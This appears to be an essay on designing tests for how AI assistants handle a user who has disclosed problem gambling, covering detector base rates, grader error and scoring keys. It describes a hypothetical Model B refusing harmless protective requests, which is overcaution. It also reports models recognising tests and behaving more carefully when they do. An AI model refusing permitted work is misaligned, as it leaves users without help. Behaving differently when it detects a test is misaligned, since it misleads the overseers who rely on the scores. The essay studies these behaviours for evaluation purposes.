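Model A would do very well on a conventional test, because it hardly ever picks a bet for Dana and never refuses a harmless request. It clearly takes the disclosure into account, since it declines to choose bets, but it adds something for the session in almost a third of the conversations. If it also does so in 30% of the film-night conversations, it offers extras to everyone and doesn't stop for a gambler who can't pay her rent. That is probably easier to correct than poor judgement about gambling, because the developer can train the model to offer fewer extras in general.

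Model B refuses nearly half of the protective requests, including the reminder to finish at eleven and the rent payment. It seems to have learned to avoid the topic of gambling. Someone who read only the second and fifth rows might choose it because it looks cautious.

Model C's help falls by an average of 13 points just after the disclosure, but that average could hide a large difference between requests. Suppose help with the weekly block falls by 43 points and help with the other three requests by 3 points each. Model C has then singled out the item with the best evidence of an effect on behaviour, as the graded rule would require if Dana's missed rent were strong evidence of harm. Ten exchanges later, the average drop has shrunk to 2 points. Model C still declines to pick bets at that point, so the disclosure still affects its answers, but it has stopped applying the disclosure to the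 calendar. This resembles the weakness Anthropic found in Sonnet 5.

### Finding the pattern in real conversations

A test like this shows what a model does when the pattern is present. To learn how often the pattern arises in real use and how the model responds then, a developer also needs a detector, a program that flags conversations that seem to contain the pattern.

Suppose 1 conversation in 200 contains it. The detector has a sensitivity of 95%, so it flags 95% of the conversations that do, and a specificity of 98%, so it correctly passes over 98% of those that don't. In 200,000 conversations the results would be:

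| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern present | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Pattern absent | 3,980 | 195,020 | 199,000 |
| Total | 4,930 | 195,070 | 200,000 |

The detector is right in 950 of its 4,930 alarms, or about 19%. As in the example of the million gamblers, most alarms are false because harmless cases are much more common.

The designed test would not reveal this problem. If the detector ran on equal numbers of conversations with no context, film nights and gambling, about 96% of its alarms would be correct, because a third of the conversations would contain the pattern. A developer that quoted this accurate test result would mislead people about how the product performs in real use. For half of its alarms to be correct in real use, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.5% at the same sensitivity.

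False alarms also accumulate for each user. If the errors were independent, someone with no problem who has a hundred conversations in a year would have an 87% chance of setting off at least one false alarm. The errors probably aren't independent, since a person who often chats about poker strategy will trigger the detector repeatedly while most people never will, so the risk is lower than 87% for most users and higher for the poker player.

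A rate of 19% is quite good for research, because a reviewer would read about five flagged conversations to find each real case, compared with about 200 conversations opened at random. It is much too low to justify withholding anything from anyone.

A second detector could help. If it were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, an alarm from both would be right about 92% of the time, and the pair would still catch 90% of the real cases. But two detectors would tend to make mistakes on the same ambiguous conversations, so an alarm from both would be right less often than that. Asking the user is a better second check because it adds information that neither detector has. If Dana replies that her employer paid her late and the rent has since gone through, the alarm was probably false.

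### Simulated users and unreliable graders

Invented users tend to disclose their problems too clearly. A model playing Dana will say in one sentence that she gambles every Friday and missed the rent, while a real person might mention on Tuesday that she is avoiding her landlord and on Friday that last week was a disaster. Developers could ask people who have had gambling problems to write the disclosures, or use conversations that real users have donated.

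Models can also detect tests. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. This could still distort a comparison between contexts. A confession about rent followed by a request for a playlist may look more like a test than a chat about films does. If the model takes extra care only when a conversation looks like a test, the scores will exaggerate how much care it takes with real gamblers.

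Tests with simulated users also can't measure how the model's conduct affects people. Anthropic notes that strong results against simulated targets in its influence campaign tests don't necessarily carry over to a real audience. Similarly, a model could score perfectly on all four measures without preventing any lost bets, and only a trial with real gamblers would reveal that.

Then somebody has to grade the conversations, and with 27,000 of them it will usually be another model. Graders make mistakes, and for rare behaviour the mistakes can swamp the result. Suppose a grader spots 90% of the conversations in which the model really did add deepening help and wrongly marks 5% of those in which it didn't. A tester can correct for this:

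true rate = (observed rate − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05)

After correction, Model A's rate stays at about 31%, because the two kinds of grader error happen to cancel out. Model C's rate falls from 6% to about 1%, and Model B's falls from 5% to zero, so all of Model B's apparent lapses could be grader errors. To make this correction, people have to mark a sample of the same conversations, with enough real lapses to measure the grader's errors. If the grader and people agreed about 78% of the time, as in the chat-log study by Moore and colleagues, small differences between models would remain in doubt.

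A grader who has read about Dana's rent may judge a complete playlist half-hearted or an ordinary one sinister. To avoid this, the grader who measures how much help the model gave should see only the request and the item the model produced, not the earlier conversation. A different grader can read the whole conversation to check for praise and extras.

Scores also change when developers revise their tests. Fable 5, with the app's system prompt, scored 96% on self-harm conversations in Anthropic's June card and 100% in the later card for Fable 5.1. Anthropic attributes such changes to routine updates. A difference between two models' scores is meaningful only if the same version of the test and the same grader were used for both.

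### The view inside the scoring key

Even a flawless grader needs instructions, and those instructions will favour one of the four views. The weekly block shows this most clearly. On the request-by-request view, Model C made a mistake each time it withheld the block from an adult with one missed rent payment, so the 43-point drop is a fault. A grader following the harm-reduction view would look for evidence that withholding the block makes Dana safer, and would give more weight to the protective requests, on which Models A and C are nearly equal.

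Under the complicity view, the right score depends on whether Dana harms anyone besides herself, and the conversations so far don't include that information. The drop is unjustified if she harms only herself, but too small if she has a son who is going without meals. A tester who takes this view seriously has to add a version of the disclosure that mentions a child, and expect a much larger change in that version alone.

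Testing the relationship view requires a conversation in which the user requests nothing. Dana wants to chat while she bets, and the grader counts how often the assistant cheers, consoles her in a way that encourages another round, prolongs the evening or asks whether anyone else knows about the rent. A model could pass every other part of the test and fail this one. The studies of warm and validating assistants suggest that the grading key should penalise endorsement but not friendliness.

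Some responses should count as failures under any view of peripheral help. A model should not refuse to make a playlist for a film night, help with a spreadsheet or remind a gambler to stop at eleven, and it should not congratulate her on planning to bet money she needs for rent. A developer can combine these failures into a single error rate and set a standard for release. For the weekly block, the timed dinner and other contested items, the developer should publish how often the model helped in each context and which answer it was aiming for. Readers who prefer a different answer can then rescore the same results.
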